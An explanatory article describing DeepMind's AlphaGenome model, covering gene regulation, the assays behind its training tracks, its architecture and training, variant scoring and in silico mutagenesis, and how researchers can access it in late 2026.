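# AlphaGenome's predictions of gene regulation from DNA sequence

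## Gene regulation and the experiments that measure it

AlphaGenome is a deep learning model from Google DeepMind that takes up to a million letters of human or mouse DNA and predicts the results of laboratory measurements of gene regulation along that stretch. Comparing its predictions for a sequence with and without a mutation gives an estimate of what the mutation does inside a cell. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues published the model in *Nature* in January 2026, in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues announced a successor in November 2026, in *AlphaGenome 2*, that focuses on effects in particular cell types.

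DNA has two strands, each a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Each letter pairs with a fixed partner on the other strand, so biologists measure DNA's length in base pairs (bp), thousands of base pairs (kb) or millions (Mb). The human genome has about three billion base pairs. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy into RNA, a related but shorter-lived molecule. Cells translate many of those RNAs into proteins. A cell "expresses" a gene when it makes the gene's RNA.

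Almost every cell in a body carries the same genome, but a neuron looks and works very differently from a white blood cell. He, Chi and Feng (2026) explain in *A Transcription Factor-Centric View of Transcription Regulation* that they differ because of gene regulation, through which each cell type expresses the genes specific to it and represses those characteristic of other types. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues write that there are hundreds of distinct cell types and states, and attribute their different programmes of gene expression to selective use of regulatory DNA that does not code for protein.

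More than 98% of observed human variation is in this non-coding DNA, according to Avsec and colleagues. A variant is a difference between someone's DNA and the reference genome, the standard sequence that researchers compare against. Non-coding variants are hard to interpret because regulatory DNA has no equivalent of the genetic code, the fixed table that gives the protein building block for every three letters of coding DNA. With that table, anyone can work out how a mutation changes a protein, though whether the change matters is a separate problem. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, point out that many different sequences can produce similar regulatory activity, and that the same sequence can have different effects in different cell types. There are also about 9 billion possible single-letter changes, three at each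 of three billion positions, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls testing each of them in the lab practically impossible.

A clear molecular effect may not cause disease. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction*, distinguish functional effects, such as a change in a gene's expression, from pathogenic ones. Whether an effect is pathogenic depends on whether the change happens in a tissue and at a stage of development where it does harm. AlphaGenome predicts functional effects, so any conclusion about disease needs further evidence.

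### From DNA to spliced RNA

The gene *WAS*, which immune cells express strongly, illustrates how many pieces of DNA can take part in regulating a single gene. *Pan-cell type continuous chromatin state annotation of 1,698 epigenomes* (Daneshpajouh, Moghul and colleagues, 2026) summarises chemical marks on the packaging of DNA across 1,698 human samples. It reports that the region where *WAS* begins is active mainly in myeloid cells, a branch of the white blood cells. It also reports signs of enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity, before, inside and after the gene, and neurons carry all of these sequences too.

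Switching on such a gene usually starts with transcription factors, proteins that bind short DNA patterns called motifs, which are some 6 to 10 letters long. One large family of factors binds CANNTG, where N stands for any letter. Motifs this short are common, so a factor with a 6-letter motif has, according to an estimate by He and colleagues, over a million potential sites in a mammalian nucleus. Experiments find a given factor at only thousands of places. Different cell types contain different sets of factors, which partly explains why *WAS* can be active in one cell and silent in another.

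Proteins probably cannot reach many of the empty sites. In the nucleus, about 146 bp of DNA wraps around each group of eight histone proteins to form a nucleosome. *Transcriptional regulation in cardiovascular aging* describes nucleosomes as the basic units of chromatin, which is DNA together with its packaging. Where nucleosomes are tightly packed, the chromatin is closed and few proteins can reach the DNA. Proteins called pioneer factors can still bind there. According to the review *A transcription factor by any other name*, they destabilise the nucleosome at their binding site and recruit enzymes that push nucleosomes aside. The DNA is then open, or accessible, and other factors can bind.

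Enzymes attach small chemical groups to the loose tails of histones, and other enzymes remove those groups. Some transcription factors bring in enzymes that add acetyl groups, which loosens the chromatin further. Others bring in enzymes that remove acetyl groups, which makes the chromatin condense.

Two kinds of regulatory DNA, promoters and enhancers, now have to come together. The promoter is the DNA around the transcription start site (TSS), the exact point where copying of the gene begins. Enhancers may lie far away from it. *Deciphering the regulatory landscape of enhancer RNAs in health and disease* cites an ENCODE estimate of more than 400,000 enhancers in the human genome. ENCODE is a public consortium that catalogues functional DNA, and its experiments supply much of AlphaGenome's training data. Chromatin folds into loops, which can bring a distant enhancer close to a promoter. The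 proteins CTCF and cohesin help to stabilise these contacts, as *Enhancer-based gene therapy* describes, while a large protein complex called Mediator connects the factors on the enhancer to the machinery at the promoter.

That machinery centres on RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies protein-coding genes into RNA. It can start only after a set of general transcription factors assembles with it at the promoter. At many genes, the enzyme then pauses after copying 50 to 70 letters and continues only when a second signal releases it.

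The RNA first copied from a gene contains exons, which the finished molecule keeps, and introns, which the cell removes. Cutting out the introns and joining the exons end to end is called splicing. Each intron begins at a splice site called a donor and ends at one called an acceptor, and the donor and acceptor that the cell joins form a splice junction. If the cell skips an exon, the same gene produces a different RNA and often a different protein. A variant that changes splicing can therefore do damage without changing how much RNA the gene makes.

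These events influence one another in both directions, not only in sequence from factor to open chromatin to marks to RNA. Open chromatin lets transcription factors bind, and bound factors open chromatin, a relation that *Chromatin Accessibility in Cancer* treats as central to regulation. Transcription also affects histone marks. Evidence collected in *Hansel, Gretel, and the Consequences of Failing to Remove Histone Methylation Breadcrumbs* indicates that histones acquire some of the marks found on active genes only as the polymerase passes. *RNA polymerase II promotes the organization of chromatin following DNA replication* reports supporting evidence that when researchers blocked transcription, newly copied DNA carried less of two enzymes that place marks of this sort. A mark on an active gene may therefore be a result of its activity rather than a cause, and predicting both the mark and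 the RNA correctly does not establish which one drives the other. Part of the information in each measurement is also already present in the rest, which affects how much a model can gain from predicting all of them together.

### How the experiments work

Nearly all the experiments, or assays, that supplied AlphaGenome's training data end the same way. A sequencing machine reads the letters of millions of short DNA fragments, software finds where in the genome each fragment came from, and researchers count the fragments, called reads, at every position. The assays differ in how they select the fragments.

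The result is a genome track, a series of values along the genome from one assay in one tissue or cell type, with one value per letter or per bin of letters. Five neighbouring positions might have the values 0, 0, 3, 12 and 9. An accessibility assay gives one track in T cells and another in B cells. If the assay identifies which DNA strand an RNA was copied from, each strand has its own track.

In RNA-seq, researchers extract RNA from a sample, convert it into DNA and sequence the pieces. Total RNA-seq uses all the RNA, while polyA plus RNA-seq uses only molecules with the tail of repeated A's that cells add to most finished messenger RNAs. Coverage is higher over the exons of active genes than over their introns, because cells have already removed most introns from the RNA.

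RNA-seq is poor at locating exactly where an RNA starts. CAGE locates the start by capturing the cap, a chemical structure at that end of the molecule. PRO-cap also captures caps, but on RNAs that the polymerase is still making, so it detects short-lived molecules that are mostly missing from the RNA that CAGE samples.

Accessibility assays expose chromatin to an enzyme that can act only where it can reach the DNA. DNase-seq uses DNase I, which cuts DNA, and counts the cuts. ATAC-seq uses a transposase, which inserts short pieces of known sequence, and counts the insertions. Neither assay identifies the proteins that hold a region open.

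ChIP-seq identifies where one chosen protein or histone mark is found along the genome. Researchers break chromatin into small pieces, pull out the pieces that stick to an antibody against that protein or mark, and sequence their DNA. AlphaGenome's ChIP-seq tracks give the result as fold change over a control, so a value of 5 means five times the control's signal in that bin.

Hi-C and Micro-C measure how DNA folds. Both fix the chromatin in place, cut the DNA, join cut ends that lie close together and sequence the joined pairs. Hi-C normally cuts at particular short sequences, while Micro-C uses an enzyme that digests the DNA between nucleosomes. The output is a contact map, a matrix with genome positions along both sides. Neighbouring stretches of DNA touch often simply because they are close along the genome, so the maps that AlphaGenome predicts use the logarithm of observed contact divided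 by the average for pairs the same distance apart. Zero means the contact expected from distance alone, and a positive value means more.

RNA-seq also measures splicing, so no separate assay is needed. A read from a spliced RNA may cover the end of one exon and the start of the next, in which case its two parts align to the genome on either side of the intron. Counting these split reads shows which donor sites the cell joined to which acceptor sites, and how often.

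These assays give the seven readouts ("modalities" in the paper) in the table. Track counts and resolutions come from Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata*.

| Readout | Assay | What a high value means | Output types (human tracks) | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | RNA-seq | The sample holds much RNA from this position | RNA-seq (667) | 1 bp |
| Transcription initiation | CAGE, PRO-cap | Many RNAs begin here | CAGE (546), PRO-cap (12) | 1 bp |
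| Chromatin accessibility | DNase-seq, ATAC-seq | Enzymes reach this DNA easily | DNase (305), ATAC (167) | 1 bp |
| Histone modifications | ChIP-seq | Histones here often carry the mark | Histone ChIP-seq (1,116) | 128 bp |
| Transcription factor binding | ChIP-seq | The factor often sits on or near this DNA | Factor ChIP-seq (1,617) | 128 bp |
| DNA contact maps | Hi-C, Micro-C | Two positions touch more than their distance predicts | Contact maps (28) | 2,048 bp |
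| Splicing | Split reads in RNA-seq | A cut point exists, cells use it often, or cells often join this pair | Splice sites (4), splice site usage (734), splice junctions (734) | 1 bp |

The paper has 11 output types. Initiation and accessibility have two each because two assays measure each of them, splicing has three, and the other four readouts have one each. Together, the output types include 5,930 human tracks and 1,128 mouse tracks, with no PRO-cap tracks for the mouse. The size of a prediction depends heavily on its resolution. For an input of 1,048,576 letters (rounded elsewhere to "a million"), an RNA-seq track has a value for every letter, a ChIP-seq track has 8,192 bins, and a contact map is a 512 by 512 grid.

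ChIP-seq accounts for 2,733 of the human tracks, or 46%, while PRO-cap covers only six kinds of sample and the contact maps twelve. This imbalance reflects which experiments laboratories have carried out, and is a poor guide to which of the measured processes matter most to a cell.

The name of a histone mark gives the histone, the position on it, and the chemical group attached there. H3K27ac is an acetyl group (ac) on histone H3, attached to the lysine (K) at position 27 of the protein chain, and H3K27me3 is three methyl groups on the same lysine. Two marks at the same position can mean nearly opposite things. In the maps of Daneshpajouh and colleagues, H3K27ac marks active enhancers when it occurs with H3K4me1 and active promoters when it occurs with H3K4me3. H3K36me3 lies along the body of a gene that the cell is transcribing, and *Liquid biopsy epigenetics* notes that its level on a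 gene correlates with the amount of RNA the gene produces.

The other two marks are repressive. H3K27me3 covers promoters and enhancers that are silent in one cell type but may well be active in another. At promoters typical of the brain, Daneshpajouh and colleagues saw the active mark H3K4me3 decline from neural stem cells to mature neurons, where H3K27me3 was highest. H3K9me3 is more permanent, and *A unified encyclopedia of human functional DNA elements* associates it with regions that stay closed in all cells, such as centromeres and telomeres, the middles and ends of chromosomes. Promoter and enhancer marks form narrow peaks, whereas H3K36me3 and the repressive marks of closed chromatin spread thinly over wide regions, so 128 bp bins lose less detail than one might expect.

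### What the measurements leave out

Most of these tracks come from bulk samples, which pool very many cells. An accessibility peak at half its possible height looks the same whether the site is always open in half of the cells or opens and closes in all of them. A tissue sample also mixes cell types, so a strong signal from a rare type can look like a weak signal from every type. AlphaGenome's developers also averaged the tracks over experiments on the same kind of sample and, for one large collection of tissues, over all the donors. They mostly chose untreated samples, which leaves out much of how cells respond to a drug or an infection.

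Each assay introduces distortions. DNase I and the transposase cut some sequences more readily than others, so part of the fine pattern in an accessibility track reflects the enzyme's sequence preference rather than the state of the chromatin. ChIP-seq depends on the quality of the antibody. RNA-seq measures how much RNA is present, which depends on how fast the cell destroys RNA as well as how fast it makes it. A model trained to reproduce the tracks will reproduce these distortions along with the biology. Avsec and colleagues list better correction of assay bias among the directions for future work.

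Even in a perfect experiment, a tall ChIP-seq peak would show only that a protein was present at a site, not that it regulated transcription. He and colleagues estimate that only about a third of Hox factor binding events in fruit flies lead to any regulation of transcription. They also cite work on the oestrogen receptor in a human cell line, which found over 31,000 binding sites but only 1,145 genes that the receptor probably activates directly. They concede that such estimates of functional binding may be somewhat too low, because a repressor bound nearby can mask a factor's effect.

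Perhaps the most awkward gap is that, according to He and colleagues, there is still no good method for measuring enhancer activity across the whole genome. They say marks such as H3K4me1 help locate candidate enhancers but reveal little about their strength. So none of AlphaGenome's 11 output types measures enhancer activity directly, and the model can represent it only through accessibility and marks at the enhancer and RNA at the gene.

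### Variants, QTLs and scores

At position 36,201,698 on chromosome 22, the reference genome has an A and some people have a C. This difference is a variant with two alleles, the reference allele A and the alternative allele C. Everyone has two copies of chromosome 22, so a person can have two A's, two C's or one of each. A model's variant effect score summarises how its prediction changes when C replaces A. If the predicted RNA from a gene fell from 8 units to 4, one natural score would be the base-2 logarithm of 4/8, which is −1.

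Checking such a score requires knowing what the variant does in people. The GTEx project measured gene expression in many tissues from many donors whose DNA it also sequenced, and in its data the C is associated with lower expression of a nearby gene, *APOL4*. The variant is therefore a quantitative trait locus (QTL), which is a variant statistically associated with a measured quantity. Geneticists call a QTL for expression an eQTL. There are also QTLs for splicing, accessibility and transcription factor binding, which correspond to the readouts that AlphaGenome predicts.

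A variant can be associated with an effect without causing it, because people inherit DNA in long blocks. A variant that has no effect but is usually inherited with a causal one shows nearly the same association (linkage disequilibrium). Fine-mapping uses statistics to estimate the probability that each variant is the cause. For example, if three variants near one gene nearly always occur together, fine-mapping might assign them probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, and a researcher would then treat the first as causal and set the others aside. The variant near *APOL4* has a probability above 0.9. Such probabilities are about the best evidence available for natural variants, but they rest on statistical assumptions, so a benchmark that treats them as the truth will contain some errors.

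Three numbers do most of the work of comparing predictions with measurements. Correlation is for quantities. The Pearson correlation r between predictions x and measurements y, with means x̄ and ȳ, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

and runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Predictions of 1, 2, 3 against measurements of 1, 3, 2 give r = 0.5. Against measurements of 10, 20, 30 they give r = 1, although every prediction is too low by a factor of ten: correlation rewards the right pattern and ignores the scale. It is also sensitive to extremes. With measurements of 1, 2 and 100 the value is 0.87, even though the order is perfect. Spearman's correlation, which uses ranks in place of the values, is 1 in that case. To keep a few towering peaks from dominating, Avsec and colleagues replace each value x by log(1 + x) before correlating most kinds of track.

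Correlation between predicted and measured expression can be computed across genes within one tissue or across tissues for one gene, and the choice matters. Some genes are active in every tissue and others in hardly any, so a model that predicted each gene's average expression for every tissue would score well across genes in the liver but would be useless for telling liver from brain. Correlating one gene's values across tissues reveals this failure.

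For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a variant disrupts splicing, the usual measures are auROC and auPRC. The auROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5. If two splice-disrupting variants score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the disrupting variant scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the auROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

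The auPRC is the share of positives among the variants ranked so far, averaged over the points in the list where each positive appears. It can be much lower than the auROC when positives are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 variants are positives, and a model ranks 10 negatives first, then all the positives, then the remaining negatives. The auROC is 0.99, because each positive ranks above 980 of the 990 negatives. The auPRC is 0.33, because a researcher who tested the variants in order would find no positives in the first ten experiments and only ten in the first twenty. Random ranking gives an auPRC about equal to the share of positives, so 0.33 is far better than chance here, where that share is 0.01, but would be worse than chance if half of the variants were positives.

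## How the model works

A sequence-to-function model is a program that predicts genome tracks from a DNA sequence. Researchers have built such models for about ten years, and Avsec and colleagues describe two trade-offs that limited the earlier ones.

Earlier models traded input length against output resolution, mostly because computers could not process long inputs at high resolution. SpliceAI (for splice sites), BPNet (for transcription factor binding) and ProCapNet (for PRO-cap tracks) predict a value for every DNA letter, but they accept only 10 kb of DNA or less, so their input cannot include both a gene and an enhancer 50 kb away. Enformer, an earlier Google DeepMind model, accepts about 200 kb and Borzoi about 500 kb, but they predict only one value per bin of 128 bp and 32 bp, respectively. Bins of that size are too coarse for splice sites, whose positions have to be exact to the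 letter.

Earlier models also traded off breadth against specialisation. ChromBPNet predicts only local accessibility, and Orca predicts only how DNA folds. Enformer and Borzoi predict several readouts but not contact maps, and such general models could lag behind specialised ones on some tasks, including splicing. A researcher with a variant of unknown effect therefore had to run several programs with different input lengths and scales, then reconcile the results.

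AlphaGenome combines a long input, single-letter resolution and all seven readouts. Its developers chose an input of 1 Mb to include most of the enhancers that affect a gene. In a set of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer–gene pairs, 465 (99%) were within 1 Mb of each other. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since experimenters tend to test candidates near the gene. The figure also doesn't apply directly to predictions about a variant, because a window centred on the variant reaches only 524 kb in each direction. A long input makes distant DNA available to the model but doesn't ensure that the model captures its effects, and Avsec and colleagues still list the influence of elements more than 100 kb away as an unsolved problem.

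### From letters to tracks

AlphaGenome is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps with about 450 million adjustable numbers, or weights. Its input is a 1 Mb window of DNA and a label for the species, human or mouse. Each DNA letter is represented by four numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0. For example, A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0).

The first part of the network, the encoder, consists mainly of convolutions. A convolution is a small pattern detector that slides along the sequence and applies the same weights at every position. The first layer covers 15 letters at a time, enough for a typical motif, and computes 768 numbers at each position. After training, one of these numbers might be high wherever the letters match CANNTG, and another wherever they resemble a splice donor.

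The encoder then halves the sequence's length by keeping the larger of every two neighbouring values, and applies new convolutions to the result. Each convolution is five positions wide, which covers 10 letters after one halving and 320 after six, so the later layers can detect combinations of motifs and the spacing between them. After seven halvings, the million positions have become 8,192 bins of 128 letters, each represented by 1,536 numbers. These numbers depend on the letters in the bin and the 513 letters on either side.

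Nothing so far relates a promoter to an enhancer 50 kb away. The next part, the transformer, does this with an operation called attention, which large language models also use. For every bin the network computes three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight w that bin i gives to bin j is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √128 + b_ij

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

and bin i then updates its own numbers with the weighted sum of all the values v_j. (The formula leaves out a step that limits extreme scores, and another that makes the scores depend on the distance between the bins.) Suppose there were only three bins to attend to, and a promoter bin scored 2 against an enhancer and 0 against two stretches of unremarkable DNA. The enhancer would get a weight of 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each, so most of what reached the promoter bin would come from the enhancer. AlphaGenome repeats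 the operation in nine successive blocks, with eight separate sets of weights in each.

AlphaGenome shortens the sequence first because attention compares every position with every other. This takes 67 million comparisons for 8,192 bins, but would take about a trillion for individual DNA letters.

Predicting contact maps requires information about pairs of positions, so the network also builds a 512 by 512 grid in which each cell represents a pair of 2,048 bp segments. It updates the grid from the bins before every second transformer block. The grid also supplies the term b_ij in the formula above, a technique similar to one in AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. The values computed for a pair of segments can therefore affect how much information passes from a distant enhancer to a promoter bin.

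Bins of 128 bp are too coarse for splice sites, so the decoder reverses the encoder, doubling the length seven times until there is again one position per letter. Doubling only copies values and cannot restore lost detail, so at each length the network adds the encoder's results from that same length. These shortcuts are called skip connections, and the whole design is called a U-Net, which computer scientists first used to outline structures in medical images. The resulting numbers at each letter combine the exact local sequence with context from the whole megabase.

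The network ends with three sets of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each describe a piece of the input. Each single DNA letter gets 1,536 numbers, each 128-bp bin gets 3,072, and each pair of 2,048-bp segments gets 128. Each output type uses the set that matches its resolution. ChIP-seq tracks use the 128-bp bins, contact maps use the pairs, and all the others use the single letters.

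An output head turns embeddings into tracks. For an RNA-seq or accessibility track, the prediction at one letter is

ŷ = s · ln(1 + exp(w · e + c))

where e is the letter's embedding, w is a list of weights that belongs to that one track, and c and s are two further numbers for the track. The logarithm and exponential only keep the prediction above zero. Most of the other heads are about as simple. The main exception is the head for splice junctions, which has to combine the embeddings of a donor and an acceptor.

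All the human tracks therefore depend on the same embeddings, and so do the mouse tracks, apart from a small adjustment for species. A liver RNA-seq track and a brain RNA-seq track start from identical numbers at every DNA letter and differ only in the weights that combine them, so an extra track adds little computation. Because the model represents a cell type only through the weights of that cell type's tracks, it cannot make predictions for a cell type that contributed no training data. AlphaGenome 2 instead takes the cell type as part of its input.

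### Fitting the weights

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the predictions resemble the measured tracks. At each step, the network processes 64 windows of 1 Mb each. A formula called the loss combines the mismatches between predictions and measurements into one number. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

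For most tracks, the loss has one part for the total signal in each eighth of the window and another for how that signal is distributed along the DNA. If the measured values are 0, 0, 3, 12 and 9, and the predictions are 0, 0, 1.5, 6 and 4.5, the distribution is exactly right but the total is half what it should be, so only the first part of the loss could be lower. Training also compresses very high peaks, so that a value 90 times the track's average counts as 50. For RNA-seq, an additional term with a small weight compares each gene's amount of RNA across tissues, which penalizes predicting the gene's average in every tissue.

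Training minimizes the sum of the losses from all the output heads, so an error in any head's predictions changes the weights that all the heads share. For instance, a convolutional filter that detects the CTCF motif can reduce errors in predicted CTCF binding, chromatin accessibility and contact maps at once.

Single-letter outputs over a megabase take a lot of memory. For one window, the single-letter embeddings alone contain 1.6 billion numbers, and training has to store many intermediate results of similar size. Avsec and colleagues split each window over eight processors. These sit on four of Google's TPU v3 machine-learning chips, according to Google DeepMind's download page for the model. Each processor handles 131,072 letters, plus a margin of 1,024 copied from each neighbour. That margin is enough for the encoder, whose convolutions reach only 513 letters beyond a bin. In the transformer,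 the processors exchange their keys and values because each bin may need information from any other.

A training run processed 64 DNA windows at a time and used 256 chips for about four hours. Avsec and Latysheva (2025) report in *AlphaGenome* that this was half the computing budget of the original Enformer.

### Why two genomes are enough to learn from

This first stage of training uses DNA only from the human and mouse reference genomes. In *AlphaGenome*, a 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kosiorek called them "just two i.i.d. examples" (i.i.d. means "independent and identically distributed", the usual assumption about training data). By comparison, image-recognition models commonly train on millions of pictures.

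The network can learn from only two genomes, human and mouse, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so each place where a motif occurs is a separate example of what the motif does. A short motif occurs at many sites, which differ in whether they are in open chromatin and whether they have a partner motif 20 letters away, for example. The network can relate these differences to differences in the tracks, so it uses variation between places in a genome instead of variation between people.

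The training software alters the windows in two ways to get more varied examples from the same data. It shifts each window by up to 1,024 letters in either direction, which makes the network less likely to rely on a site's position within the window. Half the time, it also replaces the sequence with that of the opposite strand, so GATTACA becomes TGTAATC, and reverses the tracks to match. In 15,000 training steps, the network processes about a trillion letters, covering each part of the two genomes more than a hundred times on average.

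The same reasoning suggests that the effects of distant enhancers and of mutations should be hard to learn. Motifs are plentiful, but the human genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, each in one fixed setting, so there are far fewer examples of an enhancer acting on a distant promoter than of a factor binding to a motif. The training data also contains no comparisons between two versions of the same place in the genome, so the network has to infer a mutation's effect from sequences elsewhere that resemble the mutated one. Avsec and colleagues propose remedies that include measurements from more species and large-scale experiments that alter non-coding DNA.

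### From 64 teachers to one student

A network that goes through a genome a hundred times during training could memorise much of it, so the developers tested AlphaGenome on DNA that it had not trained on. They divided each genome into eight parts and trained models on four splits, or folds. Each fold used six parts for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. They discarded any test window that overlapped a training window, since a megabase of input can extend from one part into the next.

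These fold-specific models are for testing. To use all the data for work on variants, the developers trained another 64 models on all eight parts. Because training involves chance, models with the same design and data end up with different weights and make somewhat different errors. Averaging their predictions would cancel some of the errors, but running 64 models takes 64 times as much computation as running one.

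Distillation gives a single model the benefit of averaging many models' predictions. The developers trained a new network of the same design, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the 64 existing models, the teachers, rather than the measured tracks. They put one teacher on each of 64 H100 graphics processors (GPUs) and averaged the resulting adjustments to the student at every step. Training took 250,000 steps and about three days.

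Distillation also makes it possible to train on mutated DNA. No assay measurements exist for randomly mutated sequences like these, but a teacher can predict the tracks for any sequence. During distillation, the software changes 4% of the letters at random, about 42,000 in each window, and adds on average one insertion, deletion or inversion of up to 20 letters. When Avsec and colleagues left out the random mutations, the student's score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's expression fell by 0.06.

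Training the student adds no new measurements, so if all 64 teachers make the same error on a certain kind of mutation, the student will learn that error too. The student's training also covers the whole reference genome, including the sequence around every variant in the later tests, but it never includes a measured track paired with the alternative allele. Avsec and colleagues use this student to predict the effects of variants, which takes less than a second per variant on one H100.

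### Scoring a variant

To score a variant, the software runs the model on the window twice, once with the reference allele and once with the alternative allele. Each run produces millions of values. The software reduces the difference between the runs to one number per track, using a method suited to the readout. The table shows the regions, or masks, and the formulas from Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*. REF and ALT are the predictions for the two alleles.

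| Readout | Where the predictions are compared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | Exons of one gene | ln[(mean ALT + 0.001) / (mean REF + 0.001)] |
| Initiation (CAGE), accessibility, transcription factor binding | 501 bp around the variant | log₂[(sum ALT + 1) / (sum REF + 1)] |
| Histone modifications | 2,001 bp around the variant | log₂[(sum ALT + 1) / (sum REF + 1)] |
| Contact maps | Contacts between the variant's bin and the rest of a 1 Mb window | Mean absolute difference |
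| Splice sites and their usage | The whole gene, including introns | Largest absolute difference |
| Splice junctions | Pairs of splice sites in the gene | Largest absolute log ratio |

A variant that breaks a motif changes accessibility nearby, so a narrow window is enough to score the change, and a wider one would mostly add noise. Histone marks spread further, so they need a wider window. A variant's effect on expression appears in the gene's exons, which may be hundreds of kilobases away. The scores for contact maps and splicing give the size of a change but not its direction.

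In a hypothetical example, a variant lies 30 kb from a gene. In B cells, the model predicts 799 DNase cuts in the 501 bp around the reference allele and 199 around the alternative. The accessibility score adds 1 to each count, giving log₂(200/800), or −2, for a fall to a quarter. Predicted RNA coverage over the gene's exons averages 6 with the reference allele and 3 with the alternative. The expression score adds 0.001 to each average, giving ln(3.001/6.001), or −0.69, for a fall to a half. The two scores use different logarithms, base 2 for accessibility and natural for expression.

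These raw scores do not show whether a change is unusual, because predictions vary more for some tracks than for others. The original AlphaGenome therefore also reports a quantile score, which ranks the raw score among those of 348,126 common variants on chromosome 22. A variant counted as common if its rarer allele had a frequency above 1% in at least one ancestry group. Variants with severe effects seldom become that common, so the set reasonably represents ordinary variation.

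Signed scores are ranked from −1 to 1. If 870 of the common variants, a share of 0.0025, score below −2 on the B-cell accessibility track, a score of −2 becomes a quantile score of 2 × 0.0025 − 1 = −0.995. If 1% of them score below −0.69 on the B-cell RNA-seq track, a score of −0.69 becomes a quantile score of −0.98. Both quantile scores are on the same scale, so we can compare them directly, and the change in accessibility is more unusual than the change in expression.

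The real variant near *APOL4* has a raw expression score of −1.52 in sigmoid colon tissue. By the formula in the table, the variant lowers predicted RNA to about 22% of the level predicted with the reference allele. Its quantile score rounds to −1.00, so hardly any common variants score lower on that track.

Insertions and deletions need an extra step because they shift all the letters that follow. The software lines up the alternative prediction with the reference coordinates before comparing the two predictions. It merges inserted letters into one position and keeps their highest value, so three inserted letters with predicted values of 2, 9 and 4 count as a single 9. Deleted letters count as zero.

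These scores are easy to misinterpret. If a variant raises a nearly silent gene's average coverage from 0.001 to 0.003, the expression score is 0.69, the same as for a strongly expressed gene whose RNA doubles. The software also offers a score that gives the larger of the two signals, which shows when a large ratio comes from very little signal. Scores based on a sum also miss changes in shape. If a variant moves an accessibility peak by 100 bp within the 501-bp window, the total stays the same and the score is zero.

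The large number of scores also makes them harder to interpret. A variant gets a score for each track, and expression tracks give a separate score for each gene in the window, so one variant can easily have thousands. A quantile score above 0.99 or below −0.99 is rare on any one track, but a variant with no real effect has hundreds of chances to get one. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing the relevant tissue beforehand instead of searching all the tracks for the largest value. Even a genuinely extreme quantile score does not estimate the chance that a variant causes disease.

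### In silico mutagenesis

A variant score gives the size of a predicted effect but not the reason for it. In silico mutagenesis (ISM) helps find the reason by computationally testing every possible single-letter change in a stretch of DNA.

For each letter, the software scores the three possible substitutions by their effect on one chosen output, such as a gene's predicted expression in the liver. Suppose replacing a G with A, C or T changes the score by −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3. The average is −0.6, and the G's contribution is this average with its sign reversed, +0.6. A positive contribution means that the G raises the predicted expression. Researchers usually plot the result as a row of letters whose heights show their contributions. A run of tall letters often matches the motif of a known transcription factor, which suggests a protein to investigate.

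ISM is most informative when researchers apply it to both alleles of a variant, because one changed letter can alter the contributions of its neighbours. Avsec and colleagues did this for the 20 letters around the *APOL4* variant. On the reference sequence, the tall letters resembled a splice donor, and the alternative allele disrupted this pattern. In the model, therefore, the lower expression results from a splicing error that leads to an abnormal RNA, rather than from a weaker enhancer or promoter. An expression score alone could not have distinguished between these causes.

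In silico mutagenesis (ISM) changes one DNA letter at a time, so it misses some kinds of redundancy. If either of two motifs is enough to keep an enhancer active, breaking one has little effect, and both may appear unimportant. ISM also explains only the model's prediction. Experiments are needed to test whether a cell uses the same letters in the same way.

A region of 200 letters needs 600 variant scores, which take less than ten minutes on one H100. Longer regions soon require a lot of computation. The gradient, a faster approximation included in the programming tools for AlphaGenome 2, estimates how sensitive the output is to each letter in the window from a single calculation. Google DeepMind has also carried out ISM on the entire human genome, which would take a single GPU about 285 years at one second per variant. The results form the AlphaGenome Atlas of September 2026, which Zitnik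 Lab's *Alphagenome Tools* describes as a precomputed catalogue of all roughly 9 billion possible single-letter variants. Researchers can look up scores there without running the model, but they still need to run it for insertions and deletions.

### Access in late 2026

Google DeepMind runs AlphaGenome on its own computers, and researchers can send it sequences and variants over the internet through an application programming interface (API) that is free for non-commercial use. The company's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* recommends the API for analyses that need thousands of predictions and says it is probably unsuitable for more than a million. The terms in its *FAQs* prohibit users from training machine-learning models on the API's outputs or on Atlas scores, or basing clinical decisions on them.

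The *FAQs* recommend AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses. The original model remains available for reproducing the published results, for predicting PRO-cap data, and for scoring a variant in all tissues at once, since AlphaGenome 2 handles one tissue or cell type per request. AlphaGenome 2 does not report quantile scores. It accepts inputs of about 16, 131 or 524 kb, or the full megabase, which gives the best accuracy.

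Universities, research institutes and other non-commercial organisations can also download the original model's weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and run the model on their own hardware. The code's open licence (Apache 2.0) permits commercial use, but the weights' licence does not. This restriction also covers fine-tuned versions (those trained further on new data) and new models trained on the downloaded model's predictions. The online service's terms do not allow its predictions to be used to train other models. Google DeepMind also released the training data, except for the GTEx tracks, whose licence prevented it. Kundaje Lab's *API Reference* (2026) documents another version of the model, written for the machine-learning library PyTorch, with tools for fine-tuning.

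Companies can license the model through Google Cloud's *AlphaGenome* service. They pay a fee plus the cost of the hardware, which must include a GPU with 80 GB of memory. The licence covers research but not clinical diagnosis. University laboratories can fine-tune the model on their own measurements, but the paid service does not support this.

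## Tests on DNA withheld from training

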